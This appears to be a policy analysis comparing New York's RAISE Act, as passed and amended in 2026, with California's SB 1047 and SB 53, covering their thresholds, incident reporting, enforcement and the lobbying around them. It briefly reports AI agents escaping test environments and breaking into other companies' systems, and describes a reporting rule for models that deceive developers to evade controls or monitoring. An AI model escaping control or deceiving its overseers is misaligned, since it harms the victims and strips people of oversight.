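Legislators quickly carried out their side of the deal. They introduced an Assembly version on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session began. Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S. 8828, on 8 January, according to the official print of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

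The original bill had taken 180 days to get from the legislature to Hochul. The amendment took nine days, reaching her on 20 March, according to BillSponsor. The delay in 2025 was clearly a choice, and nobody had reason to repeat it once the governor and the sponsors wanted the same text.

Neither side published the December agreement, but both described it on the day Hochul signed the bill. Hochul described it in her approval message, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, and the sponsors described it in a New York State Senate press release. The table compares their descriptions with the amendment.

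| Term announced in December | Who announced it | The 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks with standardized criteria | Hochul | Included, with ten topics that every framework must cover |
| Incident reports within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Hochul and the sponsors | Included |
| Reports also due when a developer reasonably believes an incident occurred | The sponsors | Included, with the same 72-hour limit |
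| Permission to describe the limits of a developer's knowledge if an unaffiliated third party modified the model | Hochul | No express clause |
| A new office to receive reports | Hochul and the sponsors | Included |
| Fees on developers, power to write rules and an annual report | The sponsors | Included |
| Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | The sponsors | Included |

The amendment closely matches the deal. It leaves out one term that would have helped developers, but they probably lost little, because the amendment requires only a short, plain statement of what happened, lets them amend a report when they learn more, and does not stop a large developer from arguing that someone else caused the harm. The start date also appears to have been part of the deal, because Bloomberg Government reported on 19 December that the law would take effect in January 2027. Both sides seem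 to have kept their word, and there is no sign that either reopened the terms in the three months before the final signature.

### The new office

The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, puts the office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent. The department already had some experience with technology rules, since it enforces cybersecurity requirements for financial companies. City & State New York instead placed the office in the "Department of Finance".

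The office can penalize a large developer that fails to register or pay its share of the costs, at $1,000 for each day without a proper filing plus whatever it owes. Only the attorney general can sue for the million-dollar fines, which cover failures such as not reporting an incident or not following a published safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to write and enforce rules as broad, but the attorney general's exclusive role limits the enforcement power.

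The power to write rules may matter more in the long run. The office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, such as what they did after an incident. The sponsors could regain some of what they lost this way without negotiating another bill, but only if the superintendent and the governor want to use the power.

On 21 September 2026, almost six months after signing the amendment, Hochul announced the AI oversight office's first full-time employee, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director. The office was now called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Bores and Gounardes joined Hochul at the news conference.

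By then Hochul was discussing stronger measures than those she had signed, and said the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. Several companies' AI agents had recently escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, which made the risks much harder to dismiss as hypothetical. The amendment lets the office write rules to carry out the existing law and ask for more disclosure, but requiring developers to install a kill switch would probably take a new law, and so another round of bargaining between legislators and the governor.

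DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, name their main owners and contacts, and renew the filing at least every two years. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The duty to report incidents also begins on 1 January, and the office must start publishing annual reports in 2028.

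## How much of each bill became law

Most of the duties that begin in New York on 1 January 2027 come from SB 53, which kept only part of SB 1047, Wiener's failed 2024 bill. Five of the six versions compared below are public. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is SB 1047 as passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarizes the July 2025 version of SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a copy of the signed law from an online archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the New York bill as passed, and its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the amended law. The sixth version is Hochul's redline, whose main terms come from press reports, chiefly Lapowsky's.

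The July column includes the changes the Assembly's privacy committee made that month. Distilled models are smaller models that a developer trains on a larger model's output.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | Hochul's redline, as reported | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs for one model, or over $10 million spent modifying one | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent training frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
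| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No, but developers had to explain risky releases | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents that have caused no harm | Count if they increase the risk | Count in some cases, including stolen weights | Count only for some deception by a model | Count if they increase the risk | Reportedly don't count | Count only for some deception by a model |
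| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None reported | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | None | Not reported | None |
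| State access to redacted text | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless federal law forbids it | Not reported | No, though a new rule might add it |
| Distilled models | No special rule | Included if a large developer makes them | No special rule | Included if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Oversight office | Nine-member board | None | None, but an existing emergency agency takes reports | None | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

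### Large training runs and little revenue

Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on computing power to train one very large model, and earned $40 million last year. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have imposed their full duties on it, because neither bill's coverage depended on revenue. The July version of SB 53 would have exempted it completely.

Under the two final laws, the startup is a "frontier developer" but not a "large" one. It has to publish a basic report with each new model, including details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It also has to report critical safety incidents. But it doesn't have to write a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, or tell the state about risks from models it uses internally.

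Both laws also apply their main fines only to large developers. The startup would have to report to the state if its model caused a death, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

City & State New York notes that many AI developers attract millions or billions of dollars in investment while earning little or nothing, so a frontier developer could plausibly fall below the revenue threshold. The largest companies are unlikely to, because the test counts the income of affiliates, and a company can't avoid it by moving its models to a subsidiary with no sales. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met both of California's thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The gap mostly benefits newcomers, who also get some extra time because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A startup whose sales pass $500 million in March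 keeps its lighter duties until January.

The original RAISE Act covered an ordinary model only if its final training run cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If computing became cheaper, a rich company could eventually have trained a very powerful model for less than that, and the bill would not have covered it. The amended law has no cost test, and it also counts the computing power that a developer uses to refine a model after the first training run. For companies with enough revenue, it may therefore cover more models than the original bill.

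The loss of the clause on distilled models also matters less than one of Lapowsky's sources, who said the redline "let China off the hook", suggested. The clause covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but only if their developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had made a single distilled model for $6 million would have been exempt. DeepSeek would have had to comply only if its total spending exceeded $100 million, so the clause would probably have done more to cover the smaller models of companies that already spent heavily.

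### Thefts and escapes that have not hurt anyone

The RAISE Act as passed would have required a developer to tell the state within three days of discovering that a frontier model's weights had been stolen, if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". SB 1047 had a similar rule. The July version of SB 53 allowed 15 days but did not require evidence of increased risk.

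Under both final laws, the developer doesn't have to report the theft unless it results in death or bodily injury. The 72-hour deadline that the New York sponsors won doesn't change this. It starts when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a theft that hasn't killed or injured anyone doesn't count as one.

Both laws also have a 24-hour rule for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule doesn't cover a dangerous theft unless the theft already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Even after someone is hurt, the developer may not find out that the attacker used the stolen copy of the model.

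Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies existential risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. An early report would give the authorities some time to prepare, though it wouldn't get the weights back.

The final laws have a similar gap for AI agents that escape from a test and break into another company's computers, as several did in 2026. Under the July version of SB 53, a loss of control was reportable if it damaged property or cost someone money. Under the final laws, it is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that cost its victim $5 million but injured no one would not qualify. Under the RAISE Act as passed, an incident in which a model acted without a user's request could be reportable even if it did no damage,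 as long as it showed that the risk of critical harm had increased.

Lapowsky reported that Hochul's redline required disclosure only after harm had occurred. The same is true of SB 53, with one exception, which the amended RAISE Act copies word for word. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some model escapes might qualify. The July version of SB 53 would have required a report of such deception even without the higher risk.

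The broader definitions did have a drawback. The RAISE Act as passed listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a possible incident, and a developer would have had three days to decide whether a misuse was evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. Hochul's complaint that the bill wasn't specific enough is fairly persuasive here. But legislators could have fixed this by defining the dangerous cases more carefully, which is easy to do for stolen weights.

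### Who decides whether a model is safe to release

As passed by the legislatures, both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have banned most uses of such a model inside the company.

If a developer's tests had shown that its new model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon, either earlier bill would have required the company to decide whether its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could have asked a court to block the release.

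Under the final laws, the company must publish a summary of what it found and follow its own safety framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, releasing it is illegal. If the framework allows the release with certain safeguards, the company can release the model with those safeguards. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

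The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' frameworks and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Holding companies to their own promises is useful, but it gives them a reason to promise less, because a company with a strict framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework.

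New York's wording is slightly stricter. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the amended RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The July version of SB 53 had also required "specific detail," but the marked-up summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators struck the phrase in September. The New York sponsors therefore recovered part of the requirement for detail that Wiener had lost.

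Wiener also lost a possible compromise between a ban and simple disclosure. The July version of SB 53 would have required a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. Few companies would have wanted to do that, and some might have delayed a release to avoid it. The committee's amendments would also have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut a model down. Neither requirement is in the signed law.

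New York's final law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has registered and paid its share of the new office's costs. This is the law's one condition on operating, and it does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

### Enforcement and access to information

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's maximum would have been at least $10 million for a first violation involving a newly trained model and at least $30 million for a later one, because the bill covered such models only if they cost more than $100 million. The RAISE Act originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

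SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in at least one case, however. SB 1047 reserved these fines for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer failed to publish its safety plan but nobody was in danger, the state could have sought a court order, but not the large fine. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for that failure alone.

SB 53 fines developers for failing to publish or report something, making misleading statements about risk, or breaking their own frameworks. It doesn't fine them for causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press was misleading when it calculated that the maximum fine for a disaster that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per life. Victims can still sue under other laws, but California gave up SB 1047's provision for the attorney general to seek damages, including punitive damages, from a developer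 that broke the bill's safety rules.

The final laws also give the attorneys general less information and fewer remedies. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have let officials see the parts of a safety plan that a company redacted from the published version, and would have let the state seek court orders. Under the final laws, a company that redacts a document must explain why and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to show the original to the state. Neither law expressly lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, though other laws might.

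New York may be able to recover some of this access. The new office can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The clause that permits redactions refers only to documents that developers publish, so the office could argue that it is entitled to complete copies, though companies would probably disagree.

California's general whistleblower law also fills part of the gap left by SB 53's narrower whistleblower section. SB 53's special protections do not cover an engineer who does not work on safety. But a developer that breaks its safety framework now violates state law, and the general law already protects employees who report violations. The engineer therefore has some protection when reporting a breach of the framework, but probably not when reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 1047 would have protected both kinds of report and covered contractors as well.

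New York's law has no whistleblower section because legislators dropped the one in the March 2025 bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) before the final vote.

### What New York gained by copying California

Hochul's decision to start from SB 53 also added some requirements that the legislature's bill had lacked:

- Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The bill as passed only made them keep records of their tests.
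- They must regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- The definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill as passed started at 100.
- Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

These additions make the bill as passed a less straightforward baseline than the sponsors' supporters tend to assume. That version was much stricter about dangerous releases and early warnings, but the public will probably learn more about each new model under the final law. The additions were already in SB 53, so they are weak evidence of how much leverage the sponsors had.

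Law firms differ on how similar the two states' laws are. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the laws require "identical" frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York adopted some of California's key definitions but calls other provisions "a marked departure". Both descriptions are reasonable, because companies must publish nearly the same documents in both states, but New York has built a different system for supervising them.

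### Compared with no law

The sponsors in both states did better than they would have with no law. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon its published safety policy and face little more than criticism. Now it has to keep a policy, explain major changes to it, and pay a fine if it breaks the policy and the state wins in court.

The gain is smaller in New York because California's SB 53 already applied to the same large developers. New York added faster reporting, a specialized office and a second attorney general who can sue.

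### Compared with the bills as passed

A better way to measure what Wiener lost is to compare SB 53 with SB 1047, the bill he passed before he knew what Newsom would accept. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly as the legislature passed it, so comparing the passed and signed versions would show no losses in 2025. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Wiener lost the release ban, the duty to take reasonable care, the audits, the shutdown requirement and the state's access to unredacted plans. He kept published safety plans, incident reports, narrower whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute.

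The July version of SB 53 is a useful intermediate point because both rounds of cuts came after it. The committee called the bill's approach "light-touch" in its July analysis. In September, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, called it "very light-touch".

New York's sponsors also got much less in the final law than in the bill they had passed. They kept few of the bill's distinctive provisions besides the reporting deadline, and the requirements copied from California only partly make up for the loss.

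### Compared with the governor's first offer

In New York, the sponsors did somewhat better than Hochul's first known offer, mainly by winning faster reports, higher fines for repeat violations and the new office. The amended law is also stricter than SB 53 in two smaller ways. California lets a developer choose any reasonable schedule for telling the state about internal risks, but in New York the office has to agree to the schedule. Both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own rule, but New York requires developers who do so to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. The redline may already have contained these two differences, since press reports say only that it copied SB 53 with minimal changes.

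The RAISE Act's sponsors may also have lost whistleblower protections that were in Hochul's first offer. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and the amended RAISE Act doesn't, but the press reports don't make clear whether her redline included that part of California's law. If it did, the loss would reduce the sponsors' overall gain but probably not erase it.

In California, there is no public first offer from Newsom to compare with the result. He named no terms for SB 1047, and the published amendments to SB 53 don't show which changes his office wanted.

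The expert group's report is not a good stand-in for a first offer from Newsom, because he never promised to sign a bill that followed it. Treating it as one would also imply that Wiener got less outside assessment of risks than Newsom had offered, although Newsom may never have wanted to require any. So the record can show how much Wiener gave up between 2024 and 2025, but not how much he changed Newsom's position.

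### Why counting provisions misleads

In the table, the amended RAISE Act is weaker than the bill as passed in six rows, the same in three and stronger in one. It is stronger than the redline in three rows. These totals agree with the general result, but they depend heavily on how one divides the provisions into rows. Listing every requirement that New York copied from California would add several gains over the bill as passed. Combining the two rows on incidents would hide that the sponsors kept the deadline but lost most of the events it applied to.

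Long provisions can also have little effect. Several paragraphs of SB 53 cover CalCompute, including the makeup of the 14-member group that will plan it, but none of them take effect until the legislature provides funding. The RAISE Act's release ban, by contrast, was a single 20-word sentence.

The provisions also make one another more useful. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the attorney general could have read a company's nearly complete safety plan and asked a court to stop a dangerous release. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and these could have served as evidence. Without the ban on releasing models that are too dangerous, the state can't block a release on that ground alone, so it has less use for the plan or the records. Similarly, a short reporting deadline is much more useful when the law covers incidents that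 have not yet hurt anyone.

The value of the release ban is debatable because the state might never have used it. The bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk, and few companies would have admitted that their own model posed one. An attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a model was too dangerous before anything had gone wrong.

The ban could still have influenced companies before they released a model. A company's lawyers would have had to consider how its test results would look in court, and employees who wanted to delay a release would have had a legal argument. The ban and a related duty to put appropriate safeguards in place were the main limits on what a developer could release. For anyone whose chief worry is a company knowingly releasing a dangerous model, losing the ban outweighs all the gains in wording and deadlines.

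The new office is the only gain that might nearly make up for the loss of the ban, since it can ask for more information and must recommend improvements to the law if it has any to suggest. But it can't restore the ban by itself.

### Whether the remaining duties bind

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but California's first official reports on how it is working are not due until 1 January 2027. From then on, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers by the same date.

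The public may learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts individual incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests, and the yearly summaries must be anonymous. The definition of an incident is also so narrow that a total of zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that a company failed to report an incident.

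New York's duties haven't begun, so it's too early to tell whether companies will comply. One of the first public signs will be the list of registered large developers that the new office must publish. Outsiders should be able to notice easily if a well-known company is missing.

Companies' publications are easier to check, but they are weak evidence that the laws have changed anything. In a letter reprinted in the California Legislature's analysis, Anthropic said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. A company that published a safety framework in 2024 and another in 2026 may have published the second for the same reasons as the first.

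Anthropic argued that the law would matter later, when competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. If so, the laws will constrain companies when they want to do less than they have promised. It would be good evidence for this if a company delayed a release because its framework required more testing, or if an attorney general won a case over a broken commitment. It would be evidence against it if a company published a weaker framework with a plausible justification, since both laws would normally allow that.

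Enforcement also depends on money. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to carry out SB 53, and the Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand if it had to hire staff to enforce the law. That money comes from the state's general budget, where it competes with other spending. In New York, the large developers pay for the office that supervises them, so a budget shortfall is less likely to weaken it.

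## Tech money, ambition and election campaigns

Both final laws require less of developers than the bills the legislatures first passed. The governors may have yielded to the tech industry, or they may simply have preferred light regulation. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence that money, or the fear of it, changed what a governor was willing to sign.

### Lobbying and donations in California

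Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies from January through June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. That money covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. The companies surely cared about some of these much more than others, but the total doesn't show which.

The total overstates what Meta and Google had spent on SB 1047 by June. It may well understate what the whole industry had spent by the time of the veto, because it stops two months before the bill reached Newsom and leaves out OpenAI, the investors and the trade groups that opposed the bill.

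More than half a dozen tech executives and investors also gave over $100,000 each to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the investor Ron Conway. California does not limit donations to an official who is fighting a recall, which helps explain the size of the gifts. Conway later opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

But those donations came three years before the veto, and several of the donors had made their money at companies such as DoorDash and Twilio, which SB 1047 would not have covered. The donations are good evidence that Newsom had rich supporters in tech, but not that anyone paid for a particular decision.

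Newsom's personal ties to the tech industry may have mattered more than donations. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Newsom could hear from such friends that regulation slows innovation whether or not they donated, and he may sincerely believe it. He also ran a business, and he still complains about a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop.

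The critics' best example of Newsom dealing directly with a tech company is from the same summer as SB 1047. Legislators shelved a bill that would have made Google and Meta pay news outlets for distributing their work. In its place, Newsom joined a deal in which Google and the state were to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research. The companies could have owed far more under the bill. Newspaper publishers still supported the deal. Journalists' unions, which had no part in the talks, opposed it.

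### Money on both sides in New York

Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York. Like the California figure, this total covers AI regulation in general, so it doesn't show how much was spent against the RAISE Act specifically.

The RAISE Act's sponsor, Bores, also raised money for Hochul's campaign, holding a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 shortly before her decision on the bill. Lapowsky does not identify the donors, and the money was not necessarily a reward. Hochul was running for re-election, and Democratic legislators have ordinary reasons to help a Democratic governor. But if donations are treated as evidence of influence, this money counts too, and it was raised by the side that wanted a stronger law.

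Hochul's office denied that donations affect her decisions, as any governor's office would. It did not address critics' suspicion that she feared what a rich group might spend against her.

### The ad against Bores

They had in mind Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). By then SB 53 was nearing its final votes in California, and the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision.

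In the second week of December 2025, Leading the Future released an ad attacking Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The ad said the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The primary was more than six months away, but Hochul had to decide on the bill within days. Lapowsky thought the timing suggested the group might also have been trying to influence Hochul.

That is a reasonable guess about what the group wanted. Few people who see an ad in December will remember it in June, while a governor's staff would certainly notice it. But there are other reasons to attack a candidate early, such as scaring off his donors or shaping voters' opinion of him before they know much about him. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress and has followed the spending closely, told Rogelberg that groups like this are partly "sending a signal to other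 politicians", and Hochul was one of many who could have received it.

The ad is unlikely to have caused Hochul's redline. She sent the redline on Tuesday, 9 December, the same week the ad came out, so the ad had been running for a day or two at most and may not have started yet. Her staff had also apparently taken a similar position in earlier talks.

The threat behind the ad predated it. Bores says that his race began with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him, and Hochul could easily imagine the same people spending against her in 2026. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that this may have scared her.

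Hochul made several concessions to the sponsors in the ten days after the redline, when the ad was already out, which counts against this theory. Any fear she had of Leading the Future did not stop her from giving its main target a law he could campaign on. She might have conceded more without the threat, but the record doesn't show whether she would have.

Newsday (2026) reported that Leading the Future, which had opposed the original bill, also accepted the modified version that Hochul signed. The group then spent millions more against Bores, even though he had agreed to the weaker law. This fits Kovacevich's idea that it wanted to make an example of him.

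### Governors with elections to think about

Newsom could not run for governor again after his second term, which ends in January 2027. Political observers widely expect him to run for president, and CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) treats his preparations for a campaign as common knowledge. When reporters asked in September 2026 whether he had a deadline for deciding, he said "that moment will arrive when it arrives", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He had recently told CNN that he wouldn't run if Kamala Harris did.

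Newsom's presidential ambition does not clearly explain his veto of SB 1047, because it gave him reasons both to veto the bill and to sign it. A presidential candidate needs rich donors, and signing the bill in 2024 would have put him at odds with much of Silicon Valley, as well as Nancy Pelosi and other senior Democrats. But a candidate who vetoes a safety bill also risks attacks from opponents if a disaster follows.

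By 2026 the same ambition seemed to give Newsom a reason to support regulation. CalMatters reports that in his last bill-signing season he especially wanted attention for putting guardrails on AI and standing up to President Trump. Trump had just announced a voluntary safety agreement with tech executives, and Newsom used the signing of new AI laws to attack him for not passing real laws. But Newsom still opposed a tax on billionaires that was on the November ballot.

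Ambition can thus explain both the veto in 2024 and the signatures in 2026, so it is not much use for predicting either. For sponsors, though, it does suggest that the political damage a governor expects from signing a bill can change a great deal in two years, even if the governor's own views don't.

Hochul had a more immediate election, in November 2026, against Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County. She won in a landslide, according to City & State headlines that accompany Lewis (2026), *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*. She probably had little to fear from a tech-funded campaign, but she could not have known that in December 2025.

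### Newsom's other tech bills

If Newsom generally did what the industry asked, he would have vetoed most of the tech bills it opposed. The table lists some of his decisions on bills that businesses opposed.

| Year | Bill | Main business opponents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 976, limits on addictive feeds for minors | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice | Signed |
| 2024 | SB 1047, duties and liability for frontier developers | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors | Vetoed |
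| 2025 | SB 53, transparency for frontier developers | TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA | Signed |
| 2025 | AB 566, a browser setting to refuse the sale of personal data | Tech and advertising groups | Signed |
| 2025 | AB 1064, limits on companion chatbots for minors | Tech lobby groups | Vetoed |
| 2025 | AB 93, disclosure of data centers' water use | Large tech companies, Data Center Coalition | Vetoed |
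| 2025 | SB 7, notice of automated decisions at work | Chambers of commerce | Vetoed |
| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405, rules for AI auditors | Business Software Alliance | Signed |
| 2026 | SB 947, a narrower version of SB 7 | Uber and Lyft, over a provision later dropped | Signed |

*What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) is the fullest list for a single year, covering 18 bills that Newsom signed and five that he vetoed. On this list, business opposition looks almost necessary for a veto, but far from sufficient. Tech companies or other business groups had opposed all five of the vetoed bills, but also some of those he signed, including SB 53 and AB 566.

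That is still a fairly friendly record for the industry, because Newsom often signed bills after they had been narrowed. SB 57 was originally meant to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. After heavy lobbying by the Data Center Coalition and other groups, the bill required only a study. SB 243, on companion chatbots, lost the support of leading child safety groups when legislators weakened it. Newsom's office had taken part in the discussions, but Mithani does not report what his staff asked for.

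Companies also wanted some of the new laws. Google and Meta backed the approach in AB 1043, which makes app stores ask for users' ages. In 2026, OpenAI supported both of the auditing bills that the Business Software Alliance opposed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The industry therefore often had no single position for Newsom to yield to. A company that already tests its models thoroughly, or can afford to, may not mind a law that makes its competitors do the same.

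Newsom's reasons for his 2025 vetoes resemble those he gave for vetoing SB 1047. He called SB 7 overbroad and SB 771, which would have made social media companies liable for some civil rights violations, premature. He vetoed a bill on data centers' water use because he did not want to impose requirements "without understanding the full impact" on businesses and consumers. These reasons could reflect sincere caution or be a convenient way to do what companies wanted. A call for more evidence is hard to rebut, but Newsom made versions of it often enough that he probably does prefer to move slowly.

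SB 7's history looks a lot like SB 1047's. SB 7, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to tell workers in advance about any AI system that could affect their working conditions. Newsom vetoed it in 2025. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes how McNerney returned the next year with SB 947, which left out the advance notice and the protections for gig workers, which Uber and Lyft had fought. Newsom signed SB 947, which still bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline someone.

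Like the sponsors of frontier AI bills, sponsors of bills on work faced a veto, followed with a smaller bill, and ended up with a law that had some force.

### Newsom's turn toward regulation in 2026

Newsom signed much more AI regulation in his last year as governor. At one ceremony he approved 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI, including one that makes companies liable for failing to protect a child from harm. Another new law requires AI chatbot operators to assess the risks of their chatbots before releasing them. The unions did well enough for CalMatters to headline its story *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

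Lorena Gonzalez, the labor leader who had called Newsom "enamored" with tech in 2024, now praised him for showing the country "how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work". Her praise appeared in a press release from his own office, Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), just after she had won four bills she wanted. In the same statement, she also called for further regulation.

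The two auditing laws are the most relevant to SB 53, which had lost its audit requirement in 2025. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate who may perform audits needed to comply with state law but do not require frontier developers to undergo one. They could still make Wiener's audit requirement easier to restore by helping an auditing industry develop.

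In September Newsom also issued an executive order on AI safety. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) presents it as a response to alarm over AI systems that had escaped human control, and as a revival of parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. He then named experts to help carry out the order, including work toward a "kill switch", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). SB 1047 had included a similar shutdown requirement.

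This makes it hard to argue that donors had a firm hold on Newsom, since the rich donors and the tech companies were still there. It also only partly vindicates Wiener, because an order leaves the governor in charge of the details and the next governor can withdraw it. Newsom signed his with less than four months left in office.

Newsom was still rejecting bills in 2026, when he vetoed a ban on selling people's location, biometric and other sensitive data. He called the ban "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. As in 2024, he disliked broad prohibitions and was much more willing to sign a rule aimed at a particular harm.

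### Hochul on data centers and chatbots

On 14 July 2026, Hochul ordered a one-year pause on permits for data centers that use more than 50 megawatts, according to Hughes (2026) in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Most AI companies would have liked this much less than the RAISE Act. The pause exempted hospitals, research centers and schools. Hochul also said she would try to end the data centers' sales tax exemptions the following year.

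A large AI company can easily publish a safety plan, but if it can't get a permit for a data center, it has to wait or build somewhere else. If Hochul had been in the habit of sparing the industry, it would be odd for her to stop doing so over data center permits.

Voters had more direct reasons to care about data centers than about the definition of a critical safety incident. Hochul told an audience in Brooklyn that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Her opponent, Blakeman, opposed a moratorium as too broad and said it would make New York less competitive. The pause therefore gave Hochul a popular position that her opponent rejected, four months before the election.

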